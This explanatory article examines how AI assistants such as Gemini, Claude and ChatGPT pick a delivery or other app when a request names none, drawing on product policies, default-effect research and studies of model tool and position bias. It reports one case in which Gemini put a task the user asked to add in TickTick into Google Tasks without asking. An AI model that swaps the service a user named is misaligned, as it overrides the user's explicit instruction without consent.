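# How AI assistants choose apps and services the user has not named

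## What happens when a request names no app

AI assistants have long answered questions and run simple commands such as setting timers. Since late 2025, their makers have also let them act for ordinary consumers in other companies' apps, where they fill shopping carts, request cars and file tasks. People who ask for such things usually say what they want but not how to do it. An *underspecified request* leaves open something the assistant must settle before it can act, such as which app to use. The assistant can then choose for the user, ask her, or show her the options.

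Suppose a user in the United States has two restaurant delivery apps on her phone, DoorDash and Uber Eats, and tells the phone's assistant, "order me a pizza." Either app could fulfil the request. She has specified the kind of food and implied that she wants it soon, but she hasn't said which app or restaurant to use, what size and toppings she wants, the most she would pay, where to deliver it or how much to tip.

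Most requests between people have gaps like these, and most of the gaps are harmless. A friend who goes out for pizza does not ask which street to take. A gap matters when it involves a *consequential choice*, one that affects money, data, commitments or other people in ways the user would care about. The choice of app is consequential because it decides which company receives the order and the address, and it can change the price. *Prime members can order Uber Eats on Amazon without an Uber account* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon Prime members pay no delivery fee on Uber Eats orders of $25 or more if they order through Amazon. So the bill can depend on where the order is placed, even when the delivery company is the same.

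### From the request to the checkout

Google has described the sequence in most detail, for its assistant Gemini on Android phones. "Order pizza for delivery" is one of the sample requests in Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, and it names no app. With the two delivery apps filled in, the order runs roughly like this:

1. The user speaks or types the request. Nobody has mentioned DoorDash or Uber Eats.
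2. If Gemini can do the task through a connected app, a service with a software link to Gemini, it uses that link. Otherwise it can open an ordinary phone app and work the buttons itself.
3. Gemini may ask for details before it draws up a plan. 9to5Google, describing the feature's arrival on Google's Pixel 10 phones in March 2026, mentions questions about the store and the size of a drink.
4. By this point Gemini needs an app. It may show the user a plan to review and confirm, though Google attaches the words "if needed" to that step.
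5. The first time Gemini operates a particular app, Android asks the user for permission.
6. Gemini opens the app in a virtual window, out of the user's way, and looks for a restaurant and a pizza. The user sees a card and a notification that a task is in progress. She can tap "View progress" to watch, and she can stop the task or take it over.
7. Gemini stops before payment. The user opens the app, checks the order and places it.

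The app is therefore chosen somewhere between the second step and the fourth, and Google's instructions include no step where the user picks it. If Gemini shows a plan, the plan would probably name the app. So would the permission dialog, but it appears only the first time Gemini uses an app, and someone who has two delivery apps and likes the feature will soon have approved both. The user can also see which app is in use by looking at the live view. Otherwise, she learns it at the end. A picture in Google's launch announcement shows the notification she would get: "I've prepared your order. Complete it in the DoorDash app."

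Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, asked Gemini for food from a nearby restaurant on Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the portion size and put it in the cart, then left the payment to him. If he hadn't named the app, Gemini would have chosen one and taken all these steps before he could object to the choice. At the same point, our pizza buyer has a full cart in DoorDash and nothing in Uber Eats, so switching apps means starting over. Google warns that the items may stay in the DoorDash cart if she abandons the order.

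The remaining gaps are filled as the order proceeds, some of them without any decision by the assistant. A delivery app normally has a saved address and card, and many suggest a tip. In *The Intelligent OS*, Google's announcement of the feature to app developers, McCullough (2026) counts this as an advantage because Gemini can use the context already in the user's apps. It is an advantage as long as the user is at the saved address.

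### Agents, connectors and screen automation

The program that does this work is an *AI agent*. It is built around a language model, a system that takes in text (and, in current versions, images) and produces text. A language model alone can write out a pizza order but cannot place it. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and a note of the information it needs. The model writes a call to one of the tools, and ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the model needs something from the user.

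This explains how an app can get chosen without anyone noticing. Suppose two tools on the list can both search for pizza. The model's next call goes to one of them, and the user has no chance to choose between them unless the developers have built in a pause or the model writes her a question.

Agents reach outside services in two ways. One is through a *connector*, a link that lets an assistant read from and act in an app or service through a software interface. The delivery company might offer one function that searches restaurants, another that returns a menu and another that adds an item to a cart. The agent sends "pizza" and an address to the search function and gets back a list of restaurants as data, without using a screen. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. On Android, according to Google's *Connect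 your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers can offer such functions from their own servers through that protocol or on the phone through a system called AppFunctions.

In *screen automation*, an assistant operates an app as a person would, by reading the screen, tapping and typing. For example, the assistant receives the current screen, finds the search box, taps it, types "pizza", and receives the next screen. The delivery company need not write any code for this, so Google can reach apps that have no connector. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used both connectors and screen automation, and was surprised to find screen automation less frustrating for third-party apps. It repeated an old coffee order for him on Zomato, with some back-and-forth.

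Each route limits the candidate apps before the user makes a request. The user generally has to switch on a connector first, often by logging in to an account, so a delivery app she uses every week but has never connected may not be a candidate. Google restricts screen automation on Android to assistants that the phone's maker has preloaded and to selected "target apps", according to its developer guide, *Android Computer Control*. Siddiqui found the list of those apps, which Google sends to phones from its servers. On 12 November 2026 it held 114 apps on the stable version of Android, eight more than two days earlier, and a test version of Android had 20 extra entries. Microsoft Word and Outlook were on the list, but Gemini could not yet operate them.

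Siddiqui's list included Zomato but not its rival Swiggy. If a user in Mumbai has both apps, Gemini's screen automation can operate only Zomato. She may well not know this, because Google's public pages refer only to "select apps". If she says "order me a pizza" and Gemini opens Zomato, it does so because Swiggy isn't supported, regardless of food or price.

### The products, from October 2025 to November 2026

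OpenAI added apps to ChatGPT on 6 October 2025. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that a user could call an app by name or ChatGPT could suggest one that suited the conversation, and that ChatGPT would prompt the user to connect an app the first time they used it. None of the seven launch partners delivered food, but DoorDash followed with a grocery app in January 2026. According to *DoorDash Launches Grocery Shopping App Within ChatGPT* (Perishable News, 2026), the app turned a recipe into a shopping list inside the chat and left the checkout to DoorDash. Users had to switch the app on in their settings and again in the chat, so at launch it didn't show what happens when nobody names an app. OpenAI's announcement now directs readers elsewhere for current uses, under the name "plugin".

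Google announced Gemini's screen automation in late February 2026. In the recorded demonstration, which Jacobs describes in *Google ships the AI assistant Apple promised but hasn't delivered*, a family argued over dinner in a group chat. Gemini worked out what each of them wanted and started an order on Grubhub, which the user checked and confirmed by hand. The feature reached phones in March with six apps, which 9to5Google listed as Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. Three of these were general food-delivery services, so from the start a request for pizza that named no app could have gone to any of the three. In July Google said the feature worked with more than 40 apps. On 10 November the company extended it to the UK, India and Japan, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*. It remains a beta for adults with recent high-end phones.

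Google also has a separate task mode in the Gemini app, which it made free in six countries on 17 November. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists phoning businesses and paying with tokenized cards, which replace the real card number with a stand-in, among the mode's new abilities. Unlike the screen automation described above, which stops before payment, the task mode can pay, though Google says it sometimes hands the final click back to the user.

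Anthropic's assistant Claude has had a directory of connectors since July 2025. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* lists 15 services for personal use that the company added in April 2026. They included Uber Eats but not DoorDash, so that batch would have covered one of our user's two apps. Anthropic says that when several connected apps fit a request, Claude shows them all.

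Amazon's Alexa+ and Apple's Siri AI belong in the same group. Alexa+ almost exactly matches the example. At the end of March 2026 it gained restaurant ordering through two rival services, Grubhub and Uber Eats, according to Amazon's *Alexa Plus orders food from Grubhub and Uber Eats naturally*. The user links an account with either service and builds an order by talking to an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. If the user asks for a "meat lovers pizza", Alexa+ finds the nearest item on the menu, and it shows the whole cart and the total before the user buys. However, Amazon's partnership with Grubhub ended on 5 November, and Dina writes that Prime members can no longer order Grubhub through Amazon. If that extends to Alexa+, those customers now have only one delivery service there, because of a contract they had no part in.

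Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 in mid-September 2026 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). It acts through what MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* calls App Actions, functions that an app's developer has to add, so it falls on the connector side. Engadget's *If you don't like using Siri* also stresses that how much Siri AI can do depends on how many developers add them. Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, had it fill a cart on the Indian grocery app Blinkit. It also managed his to-do list in the app TickTick without his naming the app in each request. The attraction for him was that Siri AI used the one to-do app he cared about.

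### Three questions about one pizza

Suppose the pizza arrives from DoorDash and costs $31. Whether the assistant did well depends on several questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

The assistant's pick raises questions of quality and of whose interests shaped it. Uber Eats might have had the same pizza for $26, or the user might have a DoorDash membership that makes $31 the better deal. Dina reports that when Bloomberg asked whether Uber pays Amazon a referral fee under their new arrangement, an Uber spokesperson declined to discuss the terms. Uber Eats could still be the right choice for a given customer if there were a fee, but she would have a reason to want to know about it.

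*Did the user authorise the action?* Her request for a pizza plainly covers filling a cart in a food app. It less clearly covers opening an account with a new service or changing her saved address. Her earlier permission for Gemini to operate DoorDash does not help much, because it was for using the app in general, not for placing a $31 order on a particular evening. It can also be unclear who added an item. Siddiqui's Zomato cart contained a free dessert, which either an app promotion or the assistant can add, and the checkout page looks the same in both cases.

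*Could the user see the choice and change it?* At the checkout she sees DoorDash, the restaurant and the total, and she can decline to pay. She does not see the price on Uber Eats or any sign that Uber Eats was an option, so she has almost no control over the choice of app unless she thinks to ask.

An episode from Singh's comparison shows how far the answers can diverge. He asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, and it put the task in Google Tasks, Google's own product, without checking with him. His request was fully specified because he had named the app. He could see what had happened and could presumably have moved the task by hand, but he had not authorised the switch. The silent pizza order is nearly the reverse, because the user did ask for a pizza and may well be happy with it, but she was not shown the alternative.

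## What a default is, and the rules products publish

When Gemini fills a DoorDash cart for someone who only said "order me a pizza", it applies a *default*, the option that takes effect when the user has chosen nothing. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) defines the term almost identically, as a preselected option that applies unless somebody makes an active choice. Anyone can find the default by making the same request with no app preference stated in the conversation or saved in the settings. If the order goes to DoorDash, DoorDash is the default, and if nothing happens, the default is not to order.

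A *recommendation* differs from a default because it has no effect until the user accepts it. If the assistant replies that DoorDash has a good pizza place nearby and she ignores the message, no order starts. A *habit* is something the user does herself, such as opening Uber Eats every Friday without thinking about it. If an assistant notices this and starts opening Uber Eats for her, her habit has become the assistant's default, and the assistant is now choosing. An *instruction* names the service, so no default applies. If she says "order me a pizza on Uber Eats", an assistant that uses DoorDash has disobeyed her, as Gemini disobeyed Singh when it put Singh's TickTick task in Google Tasks.

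Old settings are hard to classify as either instructions or defaults. Someone who picked a delivery app during setup three years ago did choose it, but she may have forgotten, and the app may have changed since.

Defaults also differ in whether the user can see them. If the assistant says "I'll use DoorDash unless you'd rather have Uber Eats," the user can decline the default. A *silent default* is one the assistant applies without telling the user there was a choice.

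### Four ways to fill the gap

Contracts, like requests to an assistant, leave things out, and a court enforcing one needs a rule for the missing term. The usual rule was to supply what most parties would have agreed to. In a 1989 paper on gaps in contracts, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a term the parties would *not* want sometimes works better, because it gives them a reason to spell out what they do want. An assistant can use either approach. It can also look at what the user has done before, or refuse to go on until she chooses.

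A *majoritarian default* is the option that most users would want. Suppose that, of every 100 people nearby who have both DoorDash and Uber Eats, 70 would pick DoorDash. An assistant that sends everyone to DoorDash would choose correctly for those 70 without knowing anything about them. Whether DoorDash is the best default also depends on how much each group cares. The 70 might have only a slight preference, while the other 30 pay for an Uber membership and lose money on every DoorDash order. In that case, Uber Eats would be the better default. Legal scholars have made the same point about contracts, where a bad default can harm one kind of party much more than another.

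A *personalised default* follows the user's own history. This should work better than the majority's choice when her history is long and consistent, but "what she usually does" can mean the app she uses most often or the one she has used most recently. These differ if she has ordered from Uber Eats twenty times but placed her last three orders with DoorDash because she just bought a membership there. Her history may also come from other circumstances, such as lunches her employer paid for. If the assistant's own orders count towards her history, one arbitrary choice of DoorDash makes DoorDash more likely next time, and after a few months the record shows a preference she never had.

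Ayres and Gertner's *penalty default* is an option chosen to make someone speak up. One of their examples is from American sales law, where a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract has none, but generally won't enforce a contract that has no quantity. The buyer and seller can easily write down the quantity they have in mind, whereas a court would have to guess, so the law gives them a reason to include it. For the pizza, the assistant might announce that unless the user names an app, it will order from the restaurant's own website as a guest, without her saved card or membership discount. She would probably name an app, but if she doesn't hear the announcement in time or can't easily answer, she may just get a worse order.

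In Ayres and Gertner's theory, the penalty should fall on whoever has the missing information. When a user orders a pizza through an assistant, she knows which app she likes, but only the assistant's maker knows whether a delivery company has paid to be preferred. The penalty for not disclosing that payment would therefore have to fall on the maker, for example by letting the user cancel for free.

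*Active choice* means that nothing happens until the user picks an option. For example, the assistant shows DoorDash and Uber Eats and waits. Strictly speaking, there is still a default, since a user who doesn't choose gets no pizza, and the contract without a quantity works in much the same way. Active choice spares the assistant from guessing the user's preferences, but it takes her attention, especially if she must also choose the restaurant, size, toppings and tip. The assistant could instead ask her to choose only the app and give her the most popular size.

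### How strongly defaults hold

Defaults matter partly because people often don't change the ones they dislike. The best-known evidence is about organ donation. In countries that register people as donors unless they object, registration rates are in the high nineties, while in countries where people have to sign up, they are in the tens. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) cite those figures from earlier work and examine whether defaults are as powerful elsewhere. They pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out group, which got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in group, which got it only if they asked for it.

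They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, this came to about 27 percentage points. So if 40 percent of people took an option when they had to ask for it, making it the default would typically raise that to about 67 percent.

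The results varied a lot around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that preselecting the option made people less likely to take it. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions, which are decisions about buying a product or service and would include ordering a pizza, than in other areas. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold their preferences as consumers less strongly.

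They also examined three explanations for why people keep a default. *Endorsement* means people take the default as advice from whoever set it. *Ease* means keeping it takes less effort than changing it. *Endowment* means it feels like something they already have, so switching feels like a loss. Two trained coders read each study and rated how strongly its design would trigger each of these. Studies with more endorsement or endowment found larger effects, but ease made no detectable difference. Even after accounting for all this, I² (the share of variation between results that chance can't explain) stayed above 90 percent. The coders were also working from descriptions of experiments other people had designed, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of what participants were thinking.

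Time pressure may explain part of the advantage that defaults still have. In the experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. Someone who has an assistant arrange dinner to save time is presumably closer to the people who had to decide quickly.

### The dispute over publication bias

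Averages like these can mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. In 2022 this problem led to a public argument over Mertens and colleagues' review of *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Nudges include defaults, reminders, labels and comparisons with one's neighbours. The average effect across more than 200 studies was *d* = 0.45 in the first published version and 0.43 after a correction. For defaults alone, the average in the first version was 0.62, close to the 0.68 in the earlier meta-analysis.

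Mertens and colleagues had found signs of publication bias but considered it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it severe. They reanalysed the data with a method that fits many statistical models of how bias might arise and gives most weight to those that predict the data best. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

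The estimate for "structure" nudges, the group that contains defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided because the data were about as likely if structure nudges have no average effect as if they have one. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure was 0.23, still undecided. They did not estimate defaults separately, and the structure group also includes changes to the range of options and to the consequences attached to them. Their result therefore lowers confidence in the 0.62 figure but does not provide a new estimate for defaults.

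Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They exempted defaults from their scepticism, but the only evidence they cite for this is the 2019 meta-analysis, so the exemption adds no independent support for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks for publication bias. One suggested that the missing studies had *larger* effects, and adding estimates for those studies raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution about another check, because it can mislead when results vary as widely as these do.

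The average effect of nudging is still disputed. Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) reports that a review of 14 meta-analyses also found a small positive effect that became indistinguishable from zero after correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average near zero is the wrong measure to focus on. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Centring that curve near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire and, since 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive, that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little, some doing a lot and few backfiring. Using only the positive results and adjusting for selective publication, Replication Index estimates an average of *d* = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

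This is a fair criticism of the headline "no evidence for nudging". But the 0.37 applies only to nudges with a positive result, and a designer can't know beforehand whether hers will be one of them. It seems reasonable to conclude that defaults have changed people's choices in many settings, sometimes by a lot, that 0.68 may be too high, and that the average can't be used to predict the effect in a new setting.

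### When the user never sees the default

There is a more basic problem with applying this research to the pizza order. The studies compare people who have to act to get an option with people who have to act to avoid it, and people in both groups can act. A user who doesn't know that Uber Eats was a possibility can't decline DoorDash in favour of it. The product's design therefore keeps every silent default in place until the user finds out about it. The default would still decide where the order goes even if Maier and colleagues were right that the average nudge does nothing.

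The organ-donation figures may partly reflect the same thing. Laws that presume consent count people as donors even if they have done nothing, and some of these people probably never realised they had a decision to make. A registration rate in the high nineties doesn't show how many of them would have agreed if asked.

The research on defaults becomes more relevant at the checkout, when the user first sees that her full cart is on DoorDash. Endorsement could influence her there, since she may assume the assistant had a good reason to pick DoorDash. So could endowment, because the pizza is already in the cart and feels like hers. The effect of ease is harder to judge. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that the studies they pooled hardly varied how difficult it was to leave the default, which may be why ease seemed not to matter. They contrast this with Chile, where people who didn't want to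 be organ donors could once tick a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later had to produce a notarised statement. Abandoning a DoorDash cart and starting again in Uber Eats takes much more effort than ticking a box, though less than getting a statement notarised.

A person who rejects DoorDash at Gemini's checkout also has to build another order before she gets dinner, whereas a person who rejects the preselected option in a typical study gets the alternative. This ought to make the Gemini user more likely to accept DoorDash than the studies would suggest, even if she mildly prefers Uber Eats.

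Telling users about a default may change their choices less than one might hope. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they are told about it, and that whether they already wanted the option matters more. If so, a company would lose little by announcing its default, and most users who have no preference would go along with it. But that evidence is about people who could already see an alternative. When a default is silent, disclosure tells users about an alternative they didn't know they had, which would help those who prefer the other app.

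A company could measure how many users that is with an experiment. It would give half of a group of people who have both apps the silent default and the other half an active choice, then count how many in the second half pick the app the assistant would not have chosen. The 2019 meta-analysis can't provide this number because Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default with a forced choice.

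### Google's rule for Assistant

Users can't see when an assistant applies a silent default, so a published rule may be their only way of knowing how the assistant chose it. The most detailed rule is in *Choosing a provider*, Google's help page for Google Assistant, Gemini's predecessor. The page covers any request that several companies could fulfil.

Assistant uses the provider the user has named in the request or picked in the settings. If she has done neither, Assistant ranks the candidates. The ranking can take into account which providers she uses most often or most recently, which apps she has installed or open, and which accounts she has linked to Google. Google also lists each provider's overall popularity, average rating and rate of successful responses, whether the user subscribes to it, and how well it matches the details of the request, such as a special menu item. If no provider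 clearly ranks highest, Assistant "may ask" the user to choose.

In the terms used above, Assistant follows an instruction if there is one. Otherwise it mixes a personalised default with a majoritarian one, and it keeps active choice for close calls. Our pizza buyer has two delivery apps and hasn't set a preference, so Assistant chooses by ranking them. Her twenty orders on Uber Eats count in its favour, while her three recent orders and her membership count in favour of DoorDash, as might DoorDash's popularity. Nobody outside Google could work out which app would win, because the page doesn't give weights or define "clearly". Google also says only that Assistant may ask the user in a close case, not that it will.

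Google may also rank some providers higher "in limited circumstances" because of their partnership with the company, which it says is meant to give users high-quality results. The page doesn't identify the partners or the circumstances. This is more candid than not mentioning partnerships, but if Assistant opens DoorDash for an order, a user still can't tell whether her own history or a business deal led to that choice.

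The page covers only Assistant, so it doesn't establish that Gemini inherited this rule. According to Google's description of Gemini's phone tasks, Gemini tries connected apps before screen automation, and this order can work as a selection rule. If the user has connected Uber Eats but not DoorDash, the order favours Uber Eats, even if DoorDash is cheaper and the user prefers it. When Gemini can reach both apps in the same way, the order doesn't determine which one it chooses.

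### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* describes nearly the opposite policy. Under this policy, when a user has connected both Booking.com and TripAdvisor and asks for help with a trip, Claude shows both, waits for her to pick, and "doesn't silently default to one over the other". This is active choice, and it applies even if her history strongly favours one app.

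Anthropic says that it takes no payment for recommending a connected app, has no sponsored rankings, and orders the apps by what is likely to be useful to the user, not by its partnerships. Anthropic still has some influence, because the apps have to appear in some order and users may pick the top one more often. But the user can see the other app and choose it just as easily, unlike a user who finds a DoorDash cart already filled.

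The promise covers only apps that the user has connected. If a user has connected only Uber Eats, there is no choice to make, and Claude can go ahead with that app if it fits the request. In Anthropic's example, a user who has connected Instacart asks for help with dinner, and Claude can start building a cart. To keep a connected app out of a conversation, the user has to switch it off in a menu.

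Defaults also apply after she has picked an app. If she once told Claude that she has a dog, Claude can limit a search for hiking trails to dog-friendly ones by default. Most dog owners would be pleased, but someone planning a weekend without the dog might not notice that some trails were missing.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product. Outsiders could check the central claim fairly easily by connecting two competing apps, making requests that name neither, and counting how often Claude shows both. Google's partnership clause would be much harder to test because a tester would need to know who the partners are.

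### OpenAI, Apple and Amazon

OpenAI has published more about when ChatGPT will suggest an app than about which one. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement said that apps meeting higher standards of design and functionality might appear more prominently in its app directory and in conversations. This criterion depends on OpenAI's judgment of quality, not on whether a particular user prefers DoorDash. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* contains a rule for choosing between two apps that fit equally well. Neither addresses paid suggestions, though that isn't evidence that OpenAI sells them.

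The permission settings described on the help page control when ChatGPT must ask for approval after it has chosen an app, not how it chooses one. Depending on the app, the user can have ChatGPT always ask, or let it read information, take low-risk actions or take all actions without asking. Someone who selects "Always ask" might approve an order on Uber Eats without learning that DoorDash was available.

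App developers have also wanted to know how the selection works, since their business depends on it. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked how ChatGPT decides which apps to show. A respondent who appears to work at OpenAI answered that the directory listings were "fairly manual" and that the company was experimenting with fair ways to surface connectors. Another developer, whose app had around 50 users a day, estimated that people send ChatGPT about five million queries a week that closely match it, and asked whether the automatic suggestions had started at all. He later wrote that he was down to one or two users a day. Several others complained that the category pages never changed and featured only well-known brands. These developers were frustrated and had their own apps to promote, and the thread is mostly about the directory.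 Still, if established brands get most of the exposure, users will connect those apps first, and a later rule for choosing among connected apps can't correct for that.

Apple's Siri AI can use only apps whose developers have added the functions it depends on, but that requirement doesn't determine which of two eligible apps it will use. Account linking on Alexa+ has the same limit. A customer who has linked only Uber Eats has in effect chosen it, at least for now. But when Amazon offered both Grubhub and Uber Eats, Alexa+ needed a further rule to choose between them for a customer who had linked both.

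Amazon's break with Grubhub also shows that a ranking policy can't cover every effect of a partnership. A promise never to favour partners in a ranking would not have helped the Prime members who lost Grubhub.

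## What models pick when the choice is left to them

Google's ranking for Assistant and Anthropic's promise to show every connected app that fits are written rules. Where an assistant has no such rule, the default is whichever tool its language model calls. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) audits about 37,000 runs. It describes assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as recommendation engines because they answer shopping questions by naming brands instead of listing links.

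Since 2025, several research groups have measured what models pick when the user has stated no preference. Most tested choices among products in an online shop or tools for programmers. One experiment had models choose among tools that do the same job, and another had them order food from competing restaurants, but none asked models to choose between DoorDash and Uber Eats.

### From a list of tools to a pick

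Suppose our pizza buyer has connected both delivery apps and forty other services. According to *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), software usually searches all the available tools and shortlists those whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. It then adds their names and descriptions to the model's input, and the model picks one.

A tool's description, which the user will probably never read, affects both whether the tool makes the short list and whether the model then picks it. For example, DoorDash might describe its tool as "order food for delivery from local restaurants" and Uber Eats might describe its own as "browse merchants and manage a basket". Both tools can get the user a pizza, but DoorDash's description is closer to the request "order me a pizza".

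The order of the short list can also affect the choice, because models often favour options in certain positions. A model may also name one delivery company more readily than the other if its training data mentions that company far more often.

A model that only slightly prefers one company can still send almost all users to it, depending on a setting called *temperature*. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely one. In the simplest case, where the choice comes down to one word, a probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. If DoorDash starts with a probability of 55% and its only rival has 45%, the model picks DoorDash 55 times in 100 at a temperature of 1, about 60 times at 0.5, about 88 times at 0.1, and every time at 0. Models that write out their reasoning before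 choosing are less predictable than this.

### Five tools that do the same job

Blankenstein and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a choice between two connectors. They sorted tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software interfaces, into ten groups of five. All five tools in a group did the same task, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. For each group they generated 100 requests that named no provider. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

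To measure bias, they compared the picks with an even split. If there are *K* tools and tool *i* gets a share *Pᵢ* of the picks, the bias is

δ = ½ × Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

δ is the fraction of picks that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. With two delivery apps, a 50/50 split gives 0, a 70/30 split gives 0.2, and an assistant that always uses DoorDash scores 0.5, the maximum for two tools. With five tools, the maximum is 0.8. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ separately for the tools and for positions in the list.

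All seven models favoured particular tools and particular positions in the list. The figure for tool bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the figure for position bias ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had the weakest preferences among tools, was therefore the most swayed by their order. Similarly, order decided more of the picks in groups where no tool stood out. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the large Qwen3 model tended to favour the same tools, so a user who switches assistants won't necessarily get a different pick.

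An even split is a reasonable standard of fairness between companies, but it isn't what a user wants. A person with a DoorDash membership would be annoyed if half her orders went to Uber Eats. The effect of tool order is more troubling for users, because they don't care which tool came first in a list they can't see.

Blankenstein and colleagues then looked at why models picked some tools more often than others. Of the seven features they recorded for each tool, the best predictor was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording made little consistent difference. A regression on these features explained less than 40 percent of the variation in how often models picked each tool.

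In further tests, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group moved about 34 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks. Replacing all the descriptions and input notes with random text moved 45 percent. Both effects varied widely between groups. Scrambling the tools' names had a smaller and less consistent effect, and some bias remained even when both names and descriptions were gibberish.

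In the last of these tests, the researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) full of material about one tool for identifying languages. The tool's share of picks rose from 0.6 percent to 12.8 percent, still below the 20 percent that an even split would have given it. Nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the training. Exposure can evidently create a preference, but it was not enough to make this tool the default.

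### Order on the page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to test what influences a model's choices when it shops. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Because these changes were random, any systematic effect on the picks must come from them and not from the quality of the products.

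The model was told that the shopper had no particular requirements and was asked to choose what "would work well for a typical person", which is a majoritarian default.

Allouah and colleagues analysed the picks with a conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice. It gives each product a score *U*, the sum of contributions from position, price, rating and other features. The chance of picking product *j* is e^*Uⱼ* divided by the sum of e^*U* over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, which made Claude about 3.4 (e^1.224) times as likely to pick it as an identical product directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

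The models all favoured the top row, but each favoured a different column. A shopper with no preference for position would pick each of eight identical products 12.5 percent of the time. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the product in the top left corner about 37 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the second product in the top row about 27 percent of the time and the one at the bottom right only 4.5 percent. Gemini would most often pick the third product in the top row, at about 20 percent.

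An assistant using a connector gets data rather than a page with rows and columns, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain-text ranked list. Position still mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favouring the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce this bias.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared AI shoppers with field data on human shoppers. They ran 7,000 sessions with five models and varied the *reasoning effort*, which is how much a model works through a problem before answering. The models looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank deterred them less. They were least likely to look at listings in the middle, a pattern that doesn't appear in the human data. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, and more effort reduced the penalty for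 middle listings in every model that had one.

This is encouraging, but the finding about middle listings doesn't apply to a choice between two delivery apps, because a list of two has no middle. It applies to which restaurant an assistant picks within an app. Extra reasoning also takes time and costs money, so the maker of an assistant may well run a routine pizza order at low reasoning effort, where Wadi and Ma found most of the position effects.

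### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation, built mostly by researchers at Microsoft, in which AI agents bought meals from Mexican restaurants. Each customer and each restaurant had an agent. Customers wanted one to three dishes from a restaurant with amenities such as outdoor seating. A customer's agent searched for restaurants, wrote to some of them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers also ran the simulation with building contractors in place of restaurants.

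In one test, the search returned three identical restaurants, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, regardless of its position in the results. The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted it in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

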